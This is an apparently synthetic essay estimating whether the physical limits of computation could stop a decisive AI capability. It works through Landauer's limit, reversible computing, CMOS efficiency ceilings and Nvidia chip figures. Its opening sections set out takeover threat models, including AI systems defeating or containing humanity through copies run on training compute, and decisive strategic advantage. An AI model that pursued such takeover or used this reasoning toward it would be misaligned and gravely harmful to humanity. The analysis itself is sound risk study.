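# Whether Decisive AI Capability Needs Anything Near the Physical Limits of Computation

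## The question and the units it is measured in

The laws of physics limit how much computation any machine can get from a given supply of energy and matter. This limit applies to artificial intelligence (AI), and people who write about the risks of advanced AI have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some hold that a machine as intelligent as a person would need an impractically large or even impossible amount of computing power and electricity. Others reply that the limit is so far above what an AI would need to overpower human institutions that it offers no protection.

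The reply is an argument in three steps:

1. An AI with good software needs some amount of computation, T, to gain a decisive capability: to take over from human governments, to automate AI research or to dominate the economy.
2. Physics allows some amount of computation, L, with the energy and matter at hand.
3. If T is many orders of magnitude below L, then L does not prevent the capability. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six of them make a million.)

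The third step is hard to dispute. People disagree about the sizes of T and L, and about how much the conclusion matters. L depends on how much energy the machine is assumed to have, so under the same physical laws it is very different for a home computer, a data centre and a civilisation that captures all the sun's light. The conclusion also covers only one obstacle, the limit on computation. An AI with all the computation it needs could still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list other limits that apply to any superintelligence, such as experiments that have to run in real time and the time it takes to build things. They add that it is hard to predict from such limits whether a specific feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

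### What "limits do not matter" can mean

Someone who says that physical limits do not matter for AI risk may mean that these limits do not prevent a decisive AI, that they do not delay its arrival, or that they do not affect how large a lead becomes. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether physical limits stop a decisive AI depends only on T and L, not on dates or growth rates. The estimates can be crude. For example, if T is estimated to be ten orders of magnitude below L, and both estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand in the unfavourable direction, T is still four orders of magnitude below L.

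How soon decisive AI capability arrives depends on obstacles much nearer than the physical limits of computation, such as how fast companies can build chip factories and power stations, how far the present transistor technology (CMOS) can still improve, and how quickly researchers find better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes four frictions that could hold back even a heavily automated research effort. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Research needs computing hardware for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may resist automation. Some processes take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. None of these frictions follows from thermodynamics, so a remote thermodynamic limit is no evidence that they are weak.

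How large a lead can become depends on how high the physical limits are, because growth that feeds on itself has to end somewhere. The research organisation Forethought argues in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that the remaining gains are small if AI is already close to its limits, but that eventual capabilities could be extreme if the limits are very high. Chan and colleagues also expect computational and physical limits to end any acceleration eventually, and say it is uncertain how much progress will happen before then. It is therefore consistent to believe that physical limits will not prevent an AI takeover but will determine whether the leader ends up ten times or a billion times ahead.

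### FLOP, joules and tokens

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That speed is also a conventional round figure for matching one human brain in real time, or one "brain-equivalent". The plausible range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as in Joseph Carlsmith's estimates from neuroscience.

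Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying a chip's FLOP per joule by the watts it draws gives its FLOP/s. Forethought puts present hardware at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, one brain-equivalent takes 100 watts, and a data centre that could use a full gigawatt for computation would supply 10^22 FLOP/s, or ten million brain-equivalents. Real data centres supply less because cooling and idle chips also use power. Physical limits can be stated in the same unit, because the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, caps the FLOP per joule of any machine that erases its intermediate results.

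Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model, once, and running compute is the FLOP/s that each copy needs while it works. A language model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to process each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The model multiplies each active parameter by an intermediate value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and at 50 tokens a second it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of a brain-equivalent. This estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text.

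The ratio of the computation needed to train an AI to the computation needed to run it is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, estimates that training a human-level AI takes as much computation as running it for several hundred million years. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), compares that figure with a human life, in which raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. The two ratios differ by some seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation. If AI resembles today's language models in this respect, whoever can afford to train the first human-level system could immediately run an enormous number of copies. If it resembles people, the computation used for training could run only a few copies,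 but far more people could afford to train such a system.

The last unit, effective compute, is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software. Researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result with less computation, so a fixed stock of chips can do what once required a larger one. In Genewein and colleagues' example, the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, have fallen about threefold a year. To estimate recent growth in effective compute, they multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

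A software gain measured in this unit on a giant cluster may not carry over to a small one, because some gains appear only at scale. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, yields large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low. Thermodynamics limits physical FLOP, however cleverly the software uses them, so better software lowers T but does not change L.

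### What counts as decisive

Takeover here means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity, which Karnofsky calls "defeat". Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the work of the people who now develop AI. It comes in degrees, and the worry is about high degrees of automation, where Chan and colleagues think that years of advances could shrink into months or less. Economic dominance means that AI labour produces at least as much as everyone else together, which is roughly Karnofsky's idea of a "virtual economy" as big as the human one.

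The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that could make any of these final. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens this to having an effective countermeasure against every move that opponents could make. Neither definition specifies a number of FLOP, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. Estimates of T therefore usually use a stand-in, such as the number of human-level workers that would be enough.

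An advantage also depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. If the defenders have their own AI, T for takeover rises with the computation they control. Byrnes thinks some dangers don't depend on this arms race. He argues that whether an AI can make and release a new pandemic depends mainly on its absolute ability, because the institutions with bigger AIs may fail to use them for defence, much as governments have failed to ban risky virus research.

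### Why "enough" is easier to show than "necessary"

The decisive threshold, T, is the least computation that would be enough for a decisive capability. Nobody knows how to calculate it, but the three-step argument does not need its exact value. If some system achieves a feat with a computation budget B, then T for that feat is at most B, and if B is far below L, so is T. Such an example does not show whether half of B, or a millionth of it, would also have been enough.

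A working example can use far more computation than a task requires. Byrnes describes a programmer whose exact imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor of about 3 megahertz, strained a 3-gigahertz PC. Looser imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s, so an estimate of the computing power needed to play them based on the exact version would have been more than a hundred times too high. Byrnes treats the human brain the same way. Because its computation is sufficient for human-level thought, he reads it as an upper bound on the amount needed. Chess suggests that such a bound can be very loose, since by his estimate a network with fewer than 50 million parameters plays at a superhuman level, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

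Arguments that a smaller budget would fail rule out only very small budgets. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes finds it plausible that the chip is too slow for real-time vision, which takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, more than its clock speed allows. He also doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can address could hold enough knowledge to act in a complicated world. If both points are right, they rule out the 286 but almost nothing between it and a brain-equivalent computer.

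This asymmetry favours those who say that physics will not stop a decisive AI, since they need only an upper bound on T, whereas their opponents would have to show that T exceeds L. Relying on an upper bound has two drawbacks. First, the brain is a working example of one human mind, but there is none of an AI takeover, so somebody has to judge how many minds would suffice and for how long. That judgement is much shakier than the brain estimate. Second, the bound does not settle when AI will arrive, because developers will build their first systems with whatever software they have, which may need far more than T.

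### Where the main writers stand

Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through numbers alone, since the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, about 12 of them from software, though it calls its note rough. Byrnes puts the probability at 75 per cent that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, given a few years of work on the algorithms. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already near the practical limits for conventional hardware, so matching it would use up most of the room for improvement and leave little for a sudden takeoff.

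Cannell's physics is contested, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to it directly. Even if he is right, his point mainly affects the speed of a takeoff and the size of a lead, and has little bearing on whether physical limits would prevent a decisive AI. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts. If no machine could ever match it with less power, a hundred million human-level minds would still need only one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

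## How much computation physics allows

L, the computation that physics allows, is the energy a machine has multiplied by the number of operations it can get from each joule. The Landauer limit, which IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961, caps the operations per joule of machines that erase information as they work, as practically every computer in use does.

### Why erasing a bit makes heat

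Landauer's argument starts from the fact that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the complete state of a closed system determines its past exactly. Two different complete states can therefore never turn into the same state, because the past could not then be recovered. Erasing a bit sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the information about its earlier value must end up outside the cell. *Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) explains that the circuit pushes this information into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, where nobody can keep track of it. Physicists call such untracked information entropy.

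A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times that entropy. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, erasing one bit therefore releases at least

k_B T ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

One joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. T is the temperature where the heat ends up, as Frank (2019) specifies in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*. Cooling the chip therefore does not help on Earth, because even an ideal refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved. Experimenters first confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

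In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) argues that the limit applies even when a computer's program and input determine its bits. Some critics had concluded that it does not, because such bits are not random. Bennett attributes the heat to the mechanism that resets the bit. A mechanism that can reset either value has to remove the barrier between 0 and 1 at some point. The bit can then move over twice its previous range, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber, and compressing it back takes work that ends up as heat. To avoid this loss, the machine has to use available information about the bit. For example, if a second register holds an identical copy, the machine can subtract one from the other and get zero without losing any information.

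### From erased bits to FLOP

Forethought roughly estimates how many FLOP per joule the Landauer limit allows by counting the bits each operation discards. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and produces one output, so it discards 8 bits, and the intermediate steps discard a few more. Forethought rounds the total to 10, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above present hardware.

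Real circuits discard many more bits than that. The schoolbook method of multiplying two 8-bit numbers forms 64 one-bit products and sums them with about 56 one-bit adders. Each adder needs around five logic gates, so the multiplier has some 300 gates. A conventional gate overwrites its old output whenever it computes a new one, so a multiplication can erase about 300 bits instead of 10.

Each of those erasures also uses far more energy than the minimum. The chance that thermal noise flips a signal of energy E is roughly e^(−E/k_B T), so a signal with only the Landauer energy would be wrong half the time. Reducing errors to one in 10^20 switching events takes about 46 k_B T, or 66 times the Landauer energy. At that rate, a chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, would still make an error about every 100 seconds.

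A machine could in principle recover most of that signal energy and lose only the Landauer part, but ordinary logic cannot. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for low-energy circuits, explains why. Charge can flow back to the power supply only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit un-computes the state the charge represents. An ordinary gate doesn't do this, so it loses energy on the scale of the whole signal.

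The two corrections give 300 × 46 k_B T, or about 6 × 10^-17 joules per multiplication, which is just under 2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. Wires also use 30 to 60 per cent of all the energy in conventional chips, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. With wires included, a more realistic ceiling for irreversible logic is around 10^16 FLOP per joule, which is 3,000 times lower than Forethought's figure but still 1,000 times the efficiency of present hardware.

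This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The true ceiling may be higher, because not every gate switches in every multiplication and AI models can tolerate some errors. The energy needed to move data would lower it. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, written in the 1990s, calculated that for transistors about 0.1 micrometres in size, switching a millimetre of wire takes roughly 1,200 times as much energy as switching the smallest transistor. A chip that fetched new numbers over that distance for every multiplication would use far more energy driving the wires than doing the arithmetic.

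Estimates of how far silicon is from the Landauer limit differ widely, largely because people count erasures differently. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts a 15-core Intel Xeon processor with 4.3 billion transistors three orders of magnitude from the limit if every transistor discards a bit, but describes this as the pessimistic extreme and says the real distance is probably larger. The physicist David Wolpert put silicon seven or eight orders of magnitude from the limit in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

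### Computing without erasing

Landauer saw that a machine could set unwanted results aside instead of erasing them, but he thought this only postponed the cost, because the memory would eventually fill up. In 1973 Charles Bennett, his younger colleague, found a way round the problem:

1. Run the computation in steps that lose no information, and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
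3. Run the computation backwards, so that the memory holding the intermediate results becomes blank again.

The machine then holds the input, the answer and clean memory, and it has erased nothing.

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed logic gates for such a machine. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and engineers can build any logic circuit from these gates. Michael Frank later showed that ordinary AND and OR operations are also reversible if the output starts at a known value, so reversible circuits can be made from standard transistors. In simulations, one of Frank's designs lost as little as one electron-volt per transistor per cycle, about 0.001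 per cent of the signal energy in the transistor technology he used.

Wolpert doesn't think reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit. He argues that anyone who wants to use the machine again has to erase the stored history and the old input, which cancels the energy savings. But Bennett's third step removes the history without erasing it. The old input and answer remain, though they can be tiny compared with the computation. A large language model may use 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, while specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits. Erasing 17 bits would take almost no energy, so Bennett and Frank seem to be right on this point.

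The practical drawbacks are harder to avoid. Reversible chips use adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually, and the energy they lose per operation falls roughly in proportion to their speed. At half speed, a chip loses half as much energy on each of half as many operations, so it loses a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one at full speed for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that AI is a promising use because its computations often run in parallel on many processors anyway. But by the same rule, cutting the energy per operation a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many chips to maintain the same total speed, so the savings are limited by how many chips anyone can afford.

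Reversible computing takes extra memory and extra steps. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) models a computation as a chain of steps with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the machine's state. With room for S checkpoints, a machine can complete a chain of at most 2^(S−1) steps if it removes intermediate checkpoints by reversing steps rather than erasing data. Each extra checkpoint doubles that maximum length but nearly triples the number of moves, because the machine must repeatedly undo and redo earlier work.

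Reversible moves also give off heat at any finite speed, so the most efficient machine may still erase occasionally. Thumann and Soloveichik work out the best schedule for a long computation with eight checkpoints. If an erasure takes 5 times as much energy as a reversible move, the machine should erase once every 7 steps, and if it takes 50 times as much, once every 22 steps.

Reversible hardware exists, but only on a small scale. Vasili Semenov and colleagues have built superconducting circuits that lose less energy per device than the Landauer limit allows for irreversible devices, but these circuits work only at a few degrees above absolute zero. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips with ordinary transistors. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to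 sell. He mainly blames conventional inductors, which store energy between cycles but waste too much of it, and proposes using superconducting ones instead. By his estimate, a single layer of these would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

Vaire Computing, a London start-up where Frank now works, has probably come closest to a practical chip. In May 2025 the company said that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the claim when Kahn (2025) reported it in Fortune. When the company tested its Ice River chip that August, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is tiny compared with the orders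 of magnitude that the theory allows.

Designs on paper are much more efficient. Ralph Merkle and colleagues have designed mechanical logic whose diamond-like parts turn on joints made of single chemical bonds. Nobody yet has the technology to make these parts, but the team calculates that one gate would lose 3.9 × 10^-26 joules per operation, about 74,000 times less than the Landauer limit, and that a computer built this way could reach 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP per joule.

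### Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits on speed

Even a machine that gave off no heat would have a top speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued that the energy in a piece of matter limits how fast it can process information. A mass m contains the energy mc², and dividing this by Planck's constant, h, gives Bremermann's bound:

mc²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram.

Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin instead. They proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is h divided by 2π. The maximum speed is therefore

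2E/πħ = 2mc²/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram,

which is four times Bremermann's figure. Both formulas concern the energy that a machine contains, while the Landauer limit concerns the energy that it turns into heat. They also count elementary steps on bits, and a FLOP takes many of those.

Neither formula describes a machine that anyone could build, because both treat the computer's whole mass as energy available for computing. In ordinary objects, almost all of that energy remains in the mass of the particles. Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre that releases all of it. The laptop's memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even at one error per 10^10 operations, removing the laptop's errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

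Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, though he notes that getting data in and out would be a serious problem. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later lowered his bound for the ultimate laptop by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. That still leaves more than 10^41 operations per second, so the correction hardly matters for AI.

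### What different power supplies could run

In any machine that people might build, heat limits computation well before quantum mechanics does. The table multiplies four power supplies by two efficiencies, today's 10^13 FLOP per joule and Forethought's Landauer-based figure of 3 × 10^19. It leaves out reversible computing. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts in total. The brain-equivalents use the conventional 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and every row assumes all the power goes into computation.

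| Power supply | FLOP/s today | Brain-equivalents today | FLOP/s at the Landauer-based figure | Brain-equivalents at the Landauer-based figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW chip | 10^16 | 10 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 1 GW data centre | 10^22 | 10^7 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^36 | 5 × 10^21 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^39 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^46 | 1.1 × 10^31 |

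Forethought's figure is probably too optimistic for irreversible chips. But even at the stricter figure of 10^16 FLOP per joule, a gigawatt would run ten billion brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, more than the number of people alive. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the plausible range, a gigawatt would still run a hundred million.

The figures in the two solar rows also require enough chips to use the power. With today's technology, using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 170 trillion one-kilowatt chips, or about 20,000 per person.

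## How much more efficient conventional AI chips can become

Nearly all AI chips are made in CMOS, the standard transistor technology, and CMOS will stop improving well before any machine reaches the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS in 4-bit arithmetic. They put this at about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote.

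### Energy for switches and energy for wires

Ho and colleagues add up two kinds of energy loss:

energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy lost in transistors. Each switch loses an energy Q_S, and one FLOP takes N_T switches. The second term is the energy lost in the wires between transistors. A wire of length L has a capacitance of C_L per metre, so charging it to a voltage V and discharging it again turns C_L × L × V² into heat. One FLOP involves N wires.

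The upper bound on efficiency is based on 4-bit numbers, because shorter numbers take less energy to process and neural networks tolerate them fairly well.

For Q_S, they start from the Landauer limit, which they give as 4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. That figure is k_B T, without the limit's factor of ln 2. The error doesn't affect their result, because they take the range for Q_S from earlier estimates of the energy a reliable switch needs. They use the lower end of those estimates, 3 × 10^-20 joules, and extend the upper end from 6 × 10^-19 to 10^-18 joules.

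For N_T, they count the parts of an efficient 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can usually save some. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical clock cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches per FLOP. The maximum is 3,000, which assumes that the chip needs ten times as many transistors to control the computation and make it reliable, and that all of them switch every cycle. This tenfold overhead seems realistic because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier alone would need.

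The capacitance of wires has hardly changed in decades. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, so signals slow down. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. Spreading the wires out would make the chip bigger, so signals would have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold improvement at best.

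They estimate wire length from the spacing of transistors. In present chips, the wire per transistor is about 240 nanometres, five times the distance between neighbouring gates. If that ratio holds, the wire would shrink to 190 nanometres under the industry's forecast for 2037, and to 12.5 nanometres with the smallest transistors that seem physically possible. They assume at least one wire per switch, so N has the same range as N_T.

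Voltage matters most for wires, because the energy they use depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits would work reliably at that level. Other researchers found that a multiplier uses the least energy at around 0.2 volts, since leakage grows at lower voltages. Ho and colleagues settle on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

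Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor while it is idle. Older designs could leak 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which would waste 520 watts in a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon, leak far less, and one published design would cut the total to about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues therefore ignore leakage, assuming voltages don't fall too far.

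### A worked example and the simulation

The table gives the range for each parameter and its geometric midpoint, the value that is the same factor away from both ends.

| Parameter | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m |
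| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the midpoints, the two terms come out almost equal:

- transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 joules
- wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 joules

Together they make 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per FLOP, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

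Ho and colleagues instead ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each parameter at random from its range, with some allowance for unknown correlations between parameters. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, half the hand-worked figure. The simulated figure is lower because one of the two terms is much larger than the other in most draws, which makes the typical total higher than the sum of two typical terms.

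The results had a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues convert it to 16-bit arithmetic. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. In their summary, they give the headroom as 50 to 1,000 times.

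For 8-bit numbers, the same rule gives 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about an eighth of the rough ceiling of 10^16 calculated earlier from thermal noise. The figure is lower partly because Ho and colleagues count the extra transistors that control a computation.

Even at this lower ceiling, a gigawatt would run 4.7 billion brain-equivalents, or 290 million if matching a brain required 16-bit arithmetic. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy use, about 5 × 10^20 joules, could power a training run of roughly 10^35 FLOP at 16 bits, ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

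The efficiency ceiling also sets a minimum electricity cost for computation. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid in 2023, 10^22 FLOP at 16 bits would cost at least about a dollar. Electricity is not yet the main expense. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

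The ranges describe what physics seems to permit, which engineers may never achieve. In Ho and colleagues' table of present energy costs, switching a gate takes at least 100 attojoules (10^-16 joules). A gate has around five transistors, so each accounts for about 20 attojoules. The model's most pessimistic value of Q_S is one attojoule, so it assumes at least a twentyfold improvement in switching energy.

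The voltage range may also extend too low. Ho and colleagues cite Suman Datta and colleagues' argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current. With voltages between 0.5 and 0.6, the ceiling calculated by hand falls about threefold, from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which is within the factor of five that Ho and colleagues allow for.

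The rule that energy rises with the square of precision describes multipliers well. *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) reports that on an older generation of chips, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.7, a ratio of 3.4 where the rule predicts 4. But a chip also has to move numbers, and the energy for that rises only in proportion to their length. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Nvidia's Blackwell chip, showed that it performs twice as many operations per clock cycle each time the precision halves, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4. If power stays about the same, energy per operation is proportional to the number of bits.

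The factor of 207 assumes the squared rule. If energy is instead proportional to precision, a 4-bit ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 corresponds to a 16-bit ceiling of 1.2 × 10^15. The H100's efficiency could then still have risen by a factor of 840, so the squared rule would understate the room for improvement.

Accounting for memory access, by contrast, would raise the estimated energy use. Ho and colleagues took their average wire length from the arithmetic units, though they acknowledge that fetching data from memory involves much longer wires. In their table, reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, while the 16-bit operation itself takes about 0.15.

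A chip can spread that energy over many operations by using each number repeatedly after fetching it. When a language model processes many tokens together, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for two FLOP per token. The H100 spends about 0.7 joules on 10^12 FLOP, so fetching a 16-bit parameter takes as much energy as about 110 FLOP, or 56 tokens. At the CMOS ceiling, fetching a 4-bit parameter would take as much energy as 94,000 FLOP, or 47,000 tokens, unless memory improved too. Training runs process tokens in very large batches, so they could come close to that, but a chatbot with a few users could not and would spend nearly all its energy on memory.

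*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reached much the same conclusion before large language models existed. It found that memory accesses set a minimum energy per operation, so very efficient arithmetic helps only if memory is mostly idle. Lower voltages should ease part of the problem. Sending a bit along a centimetre of ordinary wire at 0.1 volts would take about 20 femtojoules, as much as a hundred 4-bit operations at the ceiling. That is manageable if the chip reuses its data.

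The 4.7 × 10^15 figure is therefore best read as a ceiling for arithmetic-heavy work such as training. The practical ceiling for generating text a few tokens at a time is lower and depends mainly on memory.

### How close the newest chips are

The table below divides each chip's peak speed by its rated power. The speeds are for dense arithmetic, so they exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. Nvidia gives the power and the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for its Hopper and Blackwell generations. The 16-bit figures for Blackwell are based on half the 8-bit speed, as in Tirumala and Wong's presentation.

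| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^12 | none |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 2.1 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 8.3 × 10^12 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 |
| CMOS ceiling | | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^15 |

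Rubin, Nvidia's chip for 2026, has a range of efficiency figures because users can choose its power setting. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports an 1,800-watt setting for efficiency and a 2,300-watt setting for speed. The upper figures are based on the chip keeping its full speed at 1,800 watts, so they slightly overstate its efficiency.

Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Rubin at 4 bits, but this counts operations that the chip can skip because a number is zero. Chu and colleagues write that many engineers doubt skipping them will work well. The table uses the dense figure of 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

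At 4 bits, Rubin is still 240 to 310 times below the ceiling. The H100 appeared closer in 2023 because Ho and colleagues assumed it would get a sixteenfold gain from dropping to 4 bits, and real chips gain less. At 16 bits, Rubin is 130 to 170 times below the ceiling, compared with 207 for the H100. Nvidia has therefore closed 0.1 to 0.2 of the 2.3 orders of magnitude between the H100 and the ceiling at 16 bits.

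Most of the recent progress has come from representing numbers with fewer bits. Going from the H100's 16-bit arithmetic to Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic raises FLOP per joule by a factor of 11 to 14. Rubin runs 8.75 times faster at 4 bits than at 16, so the change of format accounts for a factor of 8.75 and all other improvements account for only 1.2 to 1.6.

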